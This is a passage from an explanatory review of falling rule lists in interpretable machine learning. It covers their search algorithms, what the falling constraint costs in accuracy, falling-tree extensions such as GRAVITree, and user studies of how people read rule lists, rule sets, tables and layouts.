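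The first test is that the new rule's risk must be no higher than that of the rule above it and must exceed the threshold. The second is that the cases left over must have an average risk no higher than the new rule's. Otherwise the list can never be completed, because however the leftover cases are divided into groups, at least one group has a risk as high as their average, so a later rule or the default would have a higher risk than the new rule. If the leftover cases pass, the algorithm can put them all in the default rule, and the result is a falling list. A single comparison is therefore enough to tell whether any falling list begins this way. For example, rule 1 of the breast-mass list has a risk of 85% and leaves 731 masses with an average risk of 34%, so it passes. Babbar and colleagues use the same argument about averages in their search for falling trees.

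The third test asks whether any completion could beat the best list found so far. Chen proves that no completion can cost less than the best of three options:

- Predict "negative" for all the remaining cases.
- Predict "positive" for all of them.
- Add one ideal rule that captures every remaining positive case and as few negative ones as the falling constraint allows.

The third option may not exist, since it requires an antecedent that may not be among those mined. If P positive cases remain and the last rule has risk α, the ideal rule captures all P of them but can't have a risk above α, so it must also capture at least (1/α − 1) × P negative cases.

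With w = 1 and a negligible penalty per rule, the first four rules of the breast-mass list capture 116 benign masses, which count as false alarms, and leave 75 malignant and 400 benign ones. Predicting "benign" for the rest adds 75 mistakes, and predicting "malignant" adds 400. An ideal fifth rule would capture all 75 malignant masses, but it would also have to capture at least 44 benign ones because its risk can't exceed the 63.40% of rule 4. Every falling list that starts with these four rules therefore makes at least 116 + 44 = 160 mistakes. If the search has already found a falling list that makes 155, it can discard every list that starts with these four rules without building any of them.

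Without the falling constraint, the ideal rule could capture only the 75 malignant masses, and the minimum would be 116, so a list with 155 mistakes would not rule anything out. The constraint therefore makes the search easier as well as restricting the finished list.

On the bank data, these tests left fewer than 60 of the 276 candidates at each step, except in a few early rounds, and far fewer after the third or fourth rule. Chen's method usually reached a low weighted cost sooner than the Bayesian one, although the comparison was a little unfair because the Bayesian method isn't designed to minimize that cost.

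Neither method proves that its list is the best possible. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024) state in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* that finding the best list is NP-hard even without the falling constraint. Exact algorithms such as CORELS can find the best ordinary list for datasets of moderate size. For larger datasets, Pellegrina and Vandin run an exact algorithm on a random sample large enough that the resulting list is very probably nearly as good as the best list for the full data. This method would need an extra check for falling lists, since risks that fall in a sample may rise in the full data.

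Chen thought that an exhaustive search for falling lists was realistic because the constraint excludes so many. Babbar and colleagues, who include Chen's co-author Rudin, are less hopeful, because mining produces too many candidates. (GRAVITree, their exact algorithm for falling trees, does without mined rules.)

Many lists may also be nearly as good as the best. Babbar and colleagues adapted Chen's search to keep every falling list whose objective value came within 0.02 of the best it had found. For COMPAS data on reoffending, they collected about 2,200 lists on average when antecedents could have two conditions. Which list a developer presents therefore depends partly on luck, and a doctor who dislikes one of its rules has reason to ask for another.

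### Why low-risk cases stay together

Chen proves that in an optimal list, every rule except the default has a risk above the threshold. If a non-default rule's risk were at or below the threshold, every later rule's risk would be too, since risks never rise down the list. The list would then predict "negative" for all the cases from that point on. Deleting the non-default rules from that point would move their cases to the default rule, which makes the same prediction. The shorter list would make the same mistakes with fewer rules, so the longer one can't have been optimal.

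Applying this argument to the breast-mass list with w = 1 removes rules 5 and 6. Their masses join the default rule, which then covers 475 masses with an average risk of 15.8%. A patient whose lobular mass had a risk of 39.68% and a patient at 10.38% would now both be given 15.8%. With a threshold of 50%, the yes-or-no predictions stay the same, but the change matters a great deal to a patient who wants to know her risk.

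Chen prints two lists for the bank data that show the effect clearly, one from each method. Their first four rules are identical, and the optimized list then stops. The Bayesian list divides the remaining 34,945 clients further:

| Remaining clients | Signed up | Bayesian list | Optimized list |
|---|---|---|---|
| university education and no housing loan | 460 of 3,773 | 12% | 7% |
| else single and contacted by mobile phone | 550 of 4,881 | 11% | 7% |
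| else contacted by mobile phone | 1,080 of 13,789 | 8% | 7% |
| everyone left | 504 of 12,502 | 4% | 7% |

All four groups have sign-up rates below the 12.5% threshold, so separating them doesn't lower Chen's cost, even though clients in the first group are three times as likely to sign up as those in the last. If the bank later hired more callers, only the Bayesian list would show whom to call next.

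Separating two groups that are both above the threshold doesn't improve the objective either. When w is 1, a group at 85% and one at 63% both count as "positive", and merging them into one rule would remove the penalty for one rule. Optimized lists still have several high-risk rules, mainly because no single mined antecedent captures all the right cases. The ranking among those rules comes from the falling constraint, not the objective.

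The user can move the threshold by changing w. With w = 1, the bank list had three rules, all with chances above 50%, and a default of 10%. With w = 7, it had six rules, with chances as low as 13%. A hospital that wants to distinguish among low-risk patients could choose a large w even if it doesn't think a missed case is that much worse than a false alarm, but w would then no longer reflect its priorities.

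### Nineteen cases with no falling list

The test on leftover cases can reject a reasonable list because of a small difference in risk. Chen gives an example with 14 positive and 5 negative training cases. An antecedent fits 8 of the positive cases and 3 of the negative ones, so as the first rule it would have a risk of 8/11, or 0.73. The remaining 6 positive and 2 negative cases give the default rule a risk of 6/8, or 0.75. The algorithm rejects the rule because the risk rises by about two percentage points.

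If every mined antecedent fits 8 positive and 3 negative cases, all of them fail in the same way. The only falling list left is the trivial one, which has no rules and gives everyone a risk of 14/19, or 0.74. (A list that began with the opposite condition would fall from 0.75 to 0.73, but here the stock doesn't contain it.)

Chen points out that the difference between 0.73 and 0.75 is very likely due to chance. Its standard error is about 20 percentage points, and if just one of the remaining positive cases had been negative, the default risk would have been 0.63 and the list would have been acceptable. The Bayesian formula is less strict here because it can set the factor to 1 and give both groups a risk of about 0.74, although a rule that doesn't change anyone's risk is of little use.

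### Softly falling lists and capped risks

Chen's solution is the "softly falling" rule list. The search may now build lists whose risks rise, but each rise adds to the cost. The penalty is

C₁ × Σ max(0, pⱼ − lowest risk above rule j)

where pⱼ is the observed share of positive cases in rule j, the sum includes the default rule, and C₁ sets how much violations matter. In the example with 19 cases, the penalty is C₁ × 0.023. At Chen's usual setting of 0.5 this comes to 0.011, about a fifth of the cost of one false alarm.

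After the search, the algorithm sets each rule's risk to the lowest observed risk among that rule and the rules above it. In the example, this lowers the default risk from 0.75 to 0.73. The risks in the printed list therefore never increase from one rule to the next, even where the observed risks do.

The cap is harmless in this example because 19 cases are too few to distinguish 0.73 from 0.75. The effect is similarly mild in one of the bank lists, which gives 6.9% for the default rule when 7.6% of the clients in it signed up. That difference is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

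With a smaller penalty, the cap can hide a great deal. Chen prints a bank list learned with C₁ = 0.05, which begins like this:

| | Antecedent | Signed up | Observed share | Reported chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If | last campaign succeeded and no credit in default | 978 of 1,509 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Else if | has a housing loan | 1,686 of 24,660 | 7% | 7% |
| 3. Else if | aged 50 to 59 and result of last campaign unknown | 367 of 4,173 | 9% | 7% |
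| 4. Else if | contacted by mobile phone and no credit in default | 1,927 of 10,888 | 18% | 7% |

The fourth rule covers more than a third of all the clients who signed up. At the reported probability of 7%, about 740 of its nearly 11,000 clients should have signed up, but 1,927 did. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The 7% is therefore wrong as an estimate of how likely these clients are to sign up, and the algorithm had computed the right figure before it applied the cap.

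The cap also makes the score used to select the list inaccurate, because the search counts mistakes using the observed shares. The fourth group's observed share is 18%, above the threshold of 12.5%, so the search classifies it as positive and counts 8,961 false alarms. The cap lowers the group to 7%, so the finished list predicts that none of these clients will sign up. It misses the 1,927 who did, and each miss counts as seven false alarms, which raises the group's error count to 7 × 1,927 = 13,489. The list therefore performs much worse on the training data than its selection score indicated.

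The cap still lets a reader stop early, but it changes which groups the reader finds. A bank that reads down to 12.5% will find every client whose *reported* chance is higher, but it will miss the fourth group. Because a cap can only lower a figure, the error always understates the chance. A hospital using such a list would tell patients that they are safer than the data suggest.

Averaging a rule's probability with those of its neighbors, as a Bayesian factor of 1 roughly does, would at least keep the expected total correct. Rules 2 to 4 of the bank list would each get 10%, which gives the right number of sign-ups across the three groups but is still far too low for rule 4.

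A larger penalty is a better remedy. With C₁ = 0.5, Chen's algorithm found a bank list of four rules that needed no capping, while with C₁ = 0.005 it produced 18 rules and capped many of them. Developers can also print the observed share beside the capped figure, as Chen's tables do. A bank that saw both columns would notice the 18% immediately, but also that the observed shares don't always fall from one rule to the next.

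## What the falling constraint costs in accuracy, and falling trees as a compromise

Every restriction on a model's form excludes some models, possibly including the most accurate one. Wang and Rudin therefore expected falling rule lists to lose some accuracy and tried to measure how much.

### The original tests

Wang and Rudin compared falling rule lists with four other methods by average AUROC in five-fold cross-validation. Two of those methods, random forests and support vector machines, are usually considered black boxes. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a support vector machine draws a boundary, here a curved one, between the two classes. The readmission data cover 7,944 hospital patients, and the other four datasets are public tables of 683 to 4,601 cases.

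| | Readmission | Spam | Breast masses | Breast cancer | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rule list | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Single decision tree | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

On the readmission data, lists of only six or seven rules did about as well as the other methods. They scored two points below logistic regression and one point above the random forest, and scores varied by two or three points between folds. The loss on spam is larger than it looks, because the falling lists put 9% of pairs in the wrong order and logistic regression only 3%, if a tie counts as half a mistake. Wang and Rudin conclude that accuracy sometimes suffers, but generally not by much. That seems fair for readmissions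 and breast masses, but it seems to understate the loss on spam.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from ties, because a falling rule list assigns only a few different risks. Reducing the breast-mass list to a yes or no at a threshold of 50% leaves only two groups and creates many more ties, which lowers its AUROC on the training data from 0.85 to 0.80.

Wang and Rudin tuned the settings of logistic regression and the support vector machine but not those of their own method, which may have put the lists at a disadvantage in the comparison. But outperforming the single tree and the support vector machine on the readmission data is weak evidence that the lists are accurate, because the tree was barely better than guessing and the support vector machine did badly for reasons Wang and Rudin could not explain.

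The tests also don't isolate the effect of the falling constraint, since the lists had few rules and at most two conditions per rule. On spam, the sorted nFoil rules, whose risks did not have to fall, performed just as well. This suggests the list form hurt performance there more than the falling order did.

Logistic regression is the most useful comparison because people can read it too, as a weight for each input. It beat the falling lists on all five datasets. It also matched or beat both black boxes on four of the five, so most of these problems did not need a black box.

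In a later, larger test on the 45,211 bank clients, Chen compared falling rule lists with several kinds of decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees (which add up many trees, each trained to fix earlier mistakes) and an ordinary decision list. For each method, Chen plotted the share of sign-ups it found against the share of other clients it flagged by mistake. The curves lay close together, which Chen calls possibly surprising for such a constrained model.

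However, each point on the falling-list curve comes from a different list, since Chen trained one for each of ten values of w, the number of false alarms considered as bad as one missed client. A bank that uses a single list may not be able to match the whole curve.

### Why an accurate model may also be readable

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability don't have to conflict, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. Many models of a given kind may perform nearly as well as the best one, and together these are called the Rashomon set. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it often contains a model that people can understand, which is by definition nearly as accurate as the best one.

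Noise is one reason to expect large sets. If two patients have identical records and different outcomes, no yes-or-no model can be right about both. When many cases are like this, a more complex model has little left to predict, and many simpler models come close to the best. Wang and Rudin gave an early version of this argument and cited a 1993 paper in which Robert Holte found that very simple rules did well on most commonly used datasets. His result may partly reflect which datasets researchers commonly used.

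The argument is a good reason to look for an accurate readable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. A large set might consist of millions of complicated models that differ only in details. Even if the set contains a readable model, that model may not be a short list.

Suppose ten warning signs each raise a patient's risk by the same amount, and a hospital wants to find everyone with at least five. A point score can do this by giving each sign one point. A falling rule list would need 252 rules above the threshold, one for each way of choosing five signs from ten. Rudin could say that accuracy and interpretability don't conflict here, since the point score has both. But a hospital that insisted on a falling list of six rules would lose accuracy.

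### What three or five rules can capture

Yao, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions*, measured how well a handful of rules can pick out the cases that a random forest ranks highest. They call their models rule lists, but the models are rule sets, because the rules have no order and a case only has to meet one of them. A falling rule list also becomes a rule set once a reader applies a threshold.

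The six datasets cover problems such as diabetes, loan default and reoffending. Each rule set had to capture about a tenth or a fifth of the cases, and its score was the average position of those cases in the forest's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A random tenth would score 0.5, and the top tenth of the ranking would score 0.95. On average, the best rule sets got 92.6% of the way from a random score to a perfect one, which for a tenth of the cases would mean a score of about 0.92.

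This is impressive, but the best sets had five rules with up to four conditions each, or as many as 20 conditions in total, compared with 11 in the breast-mass list. Shorter sets did worse. In the diabetes data, the best rule with two conditions, heart disease and high cholesterol, covered 7% of the patients, with an average position of 0.90. The best rule with four conditions reached 0.96 but covered only 3%. This is because the forest's predictions tend to be confident for people who have many risk factors at once, and a rule that describes these people needs many conditions and covers few patients. If three rules have to cover a fifth of the cases, each must cover almost 7% on average, which excludes the narrow rules.

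Yao and colleagues also tried checklists, which flag anyone who meets at least a certain number of conditions. "At least five of these seven" fits on a card but is equivalent to 21 separate rules. The best checklists covered 92.3% of the distance, almost as much as the rule sets. Checklists do relatively better when they have to capture more cases. They do worse when one condition matters much more than the others, because they count every condition equally.

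These scores all measure agreement with a random forest rather than with patients' outcomes, and they cover only the top of the ranking. A falling rule list must also order its high-risk groups and estimate everyone else's risk, so the results probably overstate how well a falling list of the same size can do.

### Letting the list branch

Babbar and colleagues loosen the form instead of adding rules. Their falling tree asks one yes/no question at a time, and the falling constraint applies wherever one answer leads straight to a prediction and the other leads to more questions. The direct prediction must then be at least as high as every prediction further down. In symbols, if v₁ is the leaf and v₂ is the start of the further questions,

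p(v₁) ≥ the highest p of any leaf below v₂

Babbar and colleagues prove that their general definition of a falling tree comes down to this one check. If both answers lead to predictions, or both lead to more questions, there is nothing to check. Here is an invented example for breast masses:

- **Is the shape irregular? If yes:**
  - Is the patient 60 or over? If yes, the risk is 85%.
  - If not, is the margin spiculated? If yes, the risk is 70%. If not, it is 40%.
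- **If the shape is not irregular:**
  - Is the margin spiculated? If yes, the risk is 75%.
  - If not, is the patient 60 or over? If yes, the risk is 20%. If not, it is 10%.

The constraint applies at two questions. The 85% must be at least as high as the 70% and 40% below it, and the 75% at least as high as the 20% and 10%. The constraint doesn't apply at the question about shape, because both answers lead to more questions.

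The branching cost is the number of questions like the one about shape, where both answers lead to more questions. This tree has a branching cost of 1. A tree with a cost of 0 is a rule list with one condition per rule. The learning algorithm, GRAVITree, minimizes

error rate + μ × branching cost

where the user chooses μ. At μ = 0.01, a branch has to lower training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. At μ = 1 a branch is never worth its cost, so every model is a falling rule list. Because the branching cost doesn't penalize length, the user also sets a maximum depth and a minimum number of cases for each leaf.

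### Finding every good tree

GRAVITree first finds the lowest possible value of this objective. It tries each possible question, splits the cases by the answer, solves each group as a smaller problem and combines the results. The falling constraint makes this harder than for an ordinary tree, because the solution for one group can restrict the solution for the other.

Suppose the best solution for one group is to stop and predict 60%. If the other group needs more questions, none of its predictions may exceed 60%. Alternatively, GRAVITree can use the best solution for the first group that includes another question. This removes the 60% limit, but if both groups continue, the tree incurs a penalty for branching. The algorithm computes both options and keeps the one with the lower objective value.

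It then collects the Rashomon set. If the lowest objective is 0.300 and the tolerance is 1%, the set contains every falling tree that scores 0.303 or less. GRAVITree builds the set by pairing good subtrees for the two groups and discarding pairs that break the constraint or exceed the limit. The search is exact apart from some rounding when it reuses earlier results. It took less than five minutes on every dataset except a table of home loans, which took 38 minutes.

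The whole set is useful because a doctor who objects to one tree can pick another without waiting for a new search. The number of trees to choose from depends on the data. With a tolerance of 1%, Babbar and colleagues found an average of 1,248 falling trees for the COMPAS data on reoffending, but only one for Adult, a census table used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

### Trees against lists on 21 datasets

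To compare the two forms, Babbar and colleagues ran GRAVITree with μ = 0.01 for trees and μ = 1 for lists. They split each dataset into training and test cases in five different ways, and averaged the results over every model in the Rashomon set. The figures therefore describe typical near-best models, and a developer who chose carefully might do better. Here are five of the 21 datasets:

| | Error, trees | Error, lists | Missed positives, trees | Missed positives, lists | Questions per positive case, trees | Questions per positive case, lists |
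|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.204 | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.089 | 3.39 | 2.39 |
| COMPAS | 0.331 | 0.349 | 0.379 | 0.360 | 2.98 | 3.08 |
| Heart disease | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.186 | 0.263 | 3.49 | 1.85 |
| Spam | 0.105 | 0.126 | 0.189 | 0.178 | 3.17 | 2.43 |
| Monks2 | 0.441 | 0.418 | 0.615 | 0.938 | 3.55 | 0.47 |

The trees had a lower error on 18 of the 21 datasets and the lists on two, with one tie. The median gap was about two percentage points, but on six datasets it was more than eight. But the trees missed fewer positive cases than the lists on only ten datasets, and more on another ten. On Adult, for example, the lists missed far fewer high earners but made many more false alarms.

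The Adult result is also somewhat uncertain. An appendix table with the same stated settings gives falling trees an error of 0.293, and at that error they would have no advantage over the lists.

There is no sign that longer antecedents would close the gap. The lists' rules had only one condition each, while Wang and Rudin allowed two. But when Babbar and colleagues adapted Chen's search to allow two conditions, the error was lower than that of the one-condition lists on 11 datasets and higher on ten. That search is only approximate, so the comparison is not conclusive.

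The last two columns of the table show decision sparsity, the average number of questions a reader must answer to get a prediction. Babbar and colleagues calculate it separately for positive cases, since a falling model is supposed to find those early. In the invented tree, a mass takes two questions if its risk is 85% or 75%, and three otherwise. Across the 21 datasets, positive cases took an average of 2.9 questions in the trees and 2.0 in the lists, so the trees' lower error came with about one extra question per positive case. COMPAS was the only dataset where positive cases took more questions in the lists.

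Decision sparsity can be misleading on its own. On Monks2, an artificial puzzle, the lists averaged less than half a question per positive case, so some of them must have had no questions and given every case the same prediction. Together, the lists missed 94% of the positive cases. The measure also counts easy and hard questions equally. The breast-mass list takes 2.7 rule checks per malignant mass, but most of its rules have two conditions, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

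### Against trees that need not fall

TreeFARMS finds the Rashomon set of ordinary decision trees. In a comparison on 22 datasets, its trees had a lower error than falling trees on 15 and a higher error on five. The falling trees missed fewer positive cases on 12 datasets and more on nine, and took fewer questions per positive case on 16. The falling constraint may not be responsible for all of these differences, because TreeFARMS penalizes the number of leaves, while the falling-tree algorithm penalizes the number of branches.

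Still, the errors fit the argument about noise: a constraint seems to reduce accuracy least where even the best model is often wrong. On COMPAS, where no method predicts well, ordinary trees had an error of 33.0% and falling trees 33.1%. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, which a tree can predict almost perfectly, the figures were 0.7% and 3.0%. The gaps between falling trees and falling lists also fit this pattern, since three of the four largest were on artificial datasets (Monks1, Monks3 and a table of car ratings), where hidden rules largely determine the right answers.

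Babbar and colleagues also ran GRAVITree without the falling constraint, keeping the same limit on the objective. The set for COMPAS grew from 1,248 trees to about 740,000, so roughly one in 600 of the trees within the limit was a falling tree. This doesn't confirm Rudin's argument, because they had based the limit on the best falling tree, so the larger set was certain to contain at least one.

An example from intensive care shows several of the losses in accuracy separately. The task was to use measurements, such as the worst values in patients' first 24 hours, to predict which patients would die.

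| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees), original measurements | 78% |
| XGBoost, measurements converted to yes/no inputs | 73% |
| Falling tree with two branches | 71% |
| Falling rule list | 66% |

The test set had only about 1,260 patients, so the two-point gap between XGBoost and the falling tree could be due to chance, but the five-point gap between the falling tree and the list probably isn't. Converting the measurements to yes/no inputs lost another five points. That loss doesn't show up in comparisons that give every method the converted inputs.

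Doctors can't read the percentages in these models' leaves as patients' actual risk of death. Babbar and colleagues trained the models on equal numbers of survivors and deaths, although only about 10% of the patients in the full data died. A leaf that shows 50% therefore corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Converting the percentages to actual risks keeps the leaves in the same order.

### Does early stopping survive a branch?

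In the invented tree, the constraint does not order the predictions for irregular masses relative to those for other masses. This hardly matters to a doctor with one patient. Suppose the patient's mass is neither irregular nor spiculated, and the doctor wants to know whether her risk is above 50%. The remaining predictions are 20% and 10%, so the doctor can stop without asking her age. In general, once a path reaches a question with a direct prediction at or below the threshold, every prediction beyond that question is also at or below it. If both answers to a question lead to further questions, there is no direct prediction to compare with the threshold, so the doctor has to answer it and continue.

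It matters more to a clinic that wants to know which groups are above 50%. Someone who reads down the irregular branch sees 85%, 70% and then 40%. In a falling rule list, the 40% would mean that no group above 50% was left, but here the other branch still has a group at 75%. A tree with a branching cost of 1 has two falling sequences to read, and each further branch adds another.

The tree also loses the falling list's guarantee that anyone who meets a rule's condition has a predicted risk at least as high as that rule's. A spiculated margin leads to a predicted risk of 75% in one branch, but a 50-year-old whose mass is both irregular and spiculated gets 70%.

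With enough branches, the constraint has no effect. The hard-to-search tree from earlier, with three yes/no questions for every patient and high-risk groups scattered among its eight leaves, counts as a falling tree. Every question in it leads either to two more questions or to two predictions, so the constraint never applies. The tree is penalized only for its branching cost of 3, which at μ = 0.01 is equivalent to three percentage points of training error.

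The label "falling" therefore means little unless the branching cost is low. In the intensive-care example, accuracy was 69% for the tree with one branch, 71% with two, and 69% with three, so there was no sign that more than two branches helped.

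## Whether people find ordered and constrained rules easier to use

In theory, the falling order reduces the number of rules a reader has to check, but only experiments can show whether it makes a list easier to use. Researchers have tested rule lists, rule sets, trees and tables on hundreds of volunteers. They have seldom studied whether the falling order itself helps, so their results are easy to misread.

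### Lists against tables, trees and rule sets

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues tested decision tables, trees and lists of rules on inexperienced users. A decision table is a grid that gives the prediction for each combination of conditions. They measured how well people performed several tasks with each kind of model, so their results concern interpretability in the sense of what people can do with a model. Users performed best with the tables, according to Yuan, Nov and Bertini in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021).

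Every entry in a table is complete, so readers don't have to work out hidden conditions as they do with a list. But in the checkpoint experiment by Keller and colleagues, people made the most errors with a table and the fewest with a fast-and-frugal tree. The volunteers had to learn a procedure, and a format that is good for looking things up may be bad for learning.

How easy a format is to use also depends on the reader's goal. Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better with if-then-else text than with trees or tables when they had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. This task is similar to asking which patients are at high risk.

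Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared ordered and unordered rules by giving each of 47 students from a Stanford data-mining course either a rule list (ordered) or a rule set (unordered). Both kinds of model were learned from medical records covering six diseases. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be sure that the patient had a certain disease. In two further questions, they had to describe in plain language all the patients to whom the model would assign a given disease.

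| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false answer | 28 | 36 |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

One of the most common mistakes with the lists was to describe a rule as if the rules above it didn't exist. Some students also described only one of several rules for a disease, but students with rule sets did that too.

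The descriptions test something like Doshi-Velez and Kim's loose definition, and two graders made it measurable by marking each description right or wrong. The true-or-false questions are about sufficient reasons.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Lakkaraju and colleagues had invented the rule-set algorithm they were testing. The two models also made different predictions, and the list had no rule for two of the six diseases. If half the students had the list, the figure of 397 seconds rests on only about eight correct descriptions out of roughly 47. Still, the gap between 81% and 17% is too large to dismiss.

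(Rule sets have a trap of their own, conflicts between rules, which *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* reports in models from well-known rule-learning toolkits.)

An ordered list also did poorly in a second experiment. Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, sent a quiz to 70 undergraduates in a machine-learning class, and 66 of them passed a screening question about rules. Each student then used five models, each from a different algorithm, to make predictions about two credit-card customers per model. An answer was correct if it matched the model's prediction, whether or not the customer had defaulted. This is timed forward simulation, so it measures interpretability as Kim, Khanna and Koyejo define it.

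The ordered list had the lowest accuracy of the five models. Wang's own rule sets, in which one condition can cover several values (such as "California or Texas"), tied with another kind of rule set for the highest accuracy. Wang's rule sets also took less than half as long to use as the two slowest models.

Length doesn't explain the result, because the ordered lists averaged 15 conditions and three of the other four kinds of model had more. Wang suspects that the words "else if" caused the trouble, which is plausible, but the models also differed in their rules and inputs. One of the four supposedly unordered algorithms, CBA, also normally produces an ordered list. With two customers per model, each algorithm got only 132 answers, so a small gap in accuracy could be due to chance.

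### What slows a reader down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied three features of rule sets, other than order, that could make rules hard to use. They recruited 900 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the answers of 367. Nearly all the rest had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who are fairly good at logic.

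The rules described which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not answer from prior knowledge. In three separate tasks, they worked out what to recommend to an alien, checked whether a given recommendation was right, and decided whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. The first task measures Lipton's simulatability, and the last comes close to Miller's definition.

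| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more repetition of the alien's features | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept here is a combination of inputs that the rules treat as a unit, as if "unwell" stood for "coughing or feverish". Each one cost about as much time as five or six extra lines. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. (The paper's text describes the effect of extra lines as significant only for food, but its p-values suggest that it was significant only for medicine.)

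Surprisingly, people were 13 seconds faster for medicine and 8 seconds faster for food when the rules spelled a concept out than when they used a name with a separate definition. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why any effect showed up in response times instead.

These results suggest that a radiologist would find the breast-mass list easy to use, because it is short and its repeated mentions of age probably add little difficulty. For a patient, however, "spiculated" and "lobular" are new words defined elsewhere, which is the kind of complexity that makes a list hardest to use. Developers who want a list for patients should probably replace such words before trying to remove a rule.

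Layout can matter even more than length. Yuan and colleagues recruited 338 people online, analysed the answers of 303, and showed all of them the same 18 rules about the risk of a disease. One group saw ordinary text. The other three saw versions in which each input had its own column. In that layout, the breast-mass list would look like this:

| Shape | Margin | Density | Age | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
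| irregular | | | 60 or over | 85% |
| | spiculated | | 45 or over | 78% |
| | ill-defined | | 60 or over | 69% |
| irregular | | | | 63% |
| lobular | | 2 or more | | 40% |
| round | | | 60 or over | 26% |
| | | | | 10% |

The rules came from diabetes data, but people in a pilot study had answered from intuition without reading them, so Yuan and colleagues replaced the inputs with minerals, such as calcium and magnesium, and invented a disease. In one set of questions, participants read some facts about a person and had to say what most of the matching rules predicted. They took about 40 seconds when the rules were in ordinary text and 18 or 19 seconds less when they were in columns. Nearly all answers were correct in every version.

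The other set of questions gave a prediction and asked about the rules that lead to it, such as which value of magnesium is most common among the rules that predict high risk. People answered these 7 to 11 seconds faster with columns, again with little effect on accuracy. These questions come closer than the other experiments to testing whether people can see what high-risk patients have in common.

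The study by Yuan and colleagues doesn't show whether order helps, because the high-risk rules were at the top in every version. They expect that sorting rules by outcome makes patterns easier to see, but they didn't test this. In a shorter account, *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), they recommend columns and warn only that columns take up more space.

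Changing the layout while leaving every rule and prediction the same can therefore reduce the reader's time by nearly half. This is hard to reconcile with the view that interpretability belongs to the model alone, unless layout counts as part of the model's form. It also makes comparisons between formats harder to interpret, since a decision table may outperform a list of rules partly because of its columns.

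### Reading rules and remembering them

Wang and Rudin imagined doctors carrying falling rule lists on laminated cards, and there is some evidence that this is a good idea. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared rules with the weights of a linear model. They analysed data from 340 people, after excluding 300 others who failed a comprehension test. The rules were small decision trees with at most three questions on any path.

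The trees and the weights both approximated a neural network that sorted wines or mushrooms into two types. Each matched the network's output on 90% of the cases that participants saw. Participants predicted the network's output for 40 wines or mushrooms, sometimes with the tree or weights in view and sometimes without.

With the tree in view, people judged 79% of the mushrooms and 75% of the wines correctly, compared with 64% of each without it. People who had studied weights did about as well without them as with them, which suggests that weights are easier to remember. But weights weren't better overall, since with the explanation in view, people judged 79% of the mushrooms correctly using trees and 66% using weights. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the mushroom data suited trees because its relationships were less linear, and that the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

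They also asked people to change one input so that the network would give the other answer. For wines, people succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference. Predicting an output and knowing how to change it are evidently different skills, as the definitions by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo and by Miller suggest.

Nearly everyone in the checkpoint experiment could reproduce the fast-and-frugal tree, but the wine and mushroom trees were hard to remember. This may be because the checkpoint tree asked about simple things, such as whether a vehicle slowed down, whereas the other two used numerical thresholds. A falling rule list with age limits of 45 and 60 would probably be harder to remember than the checkpoint tree but easier than the other two.

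People may also like a model for reasons unrelated to how well they understand it. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of writing models for loans and online fraud: a formula that multiplies inputs, a "directional" rule, and two forms based on points. With each of the four, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. People in finance and risk chose the directional rule in 57% of their assessments and a points form in 29%. AI researchers chose a points form in 72% and the directional rule in 18%.

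Like Pazzani's survey of neurologists, those percentages measure what people are willing to use. Nearly everyone understood the basic effect of a condition in every form, so the preferences are weak evidence about comprehension. But they suggest that developers shouldn't choose a model's format by asking other developers.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People want readable models partly so that they can catch errors, but the evidence that readability helps them do so is discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two or eight inputs, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The predictions were the same for nearly every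 apartment, so any difference in how participants responded had to come from how the model looked.

The 1,250 participants in the first experiment began by guessing what the model would predict. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model did best, which isn't surprising, because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

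Participants then saw the model's prediction and estimated the price themselves. For ordinary apartments, copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate on average, but people with the clear, two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden, eight-input one.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where 750 people saw prices at a tenth of the New York level.

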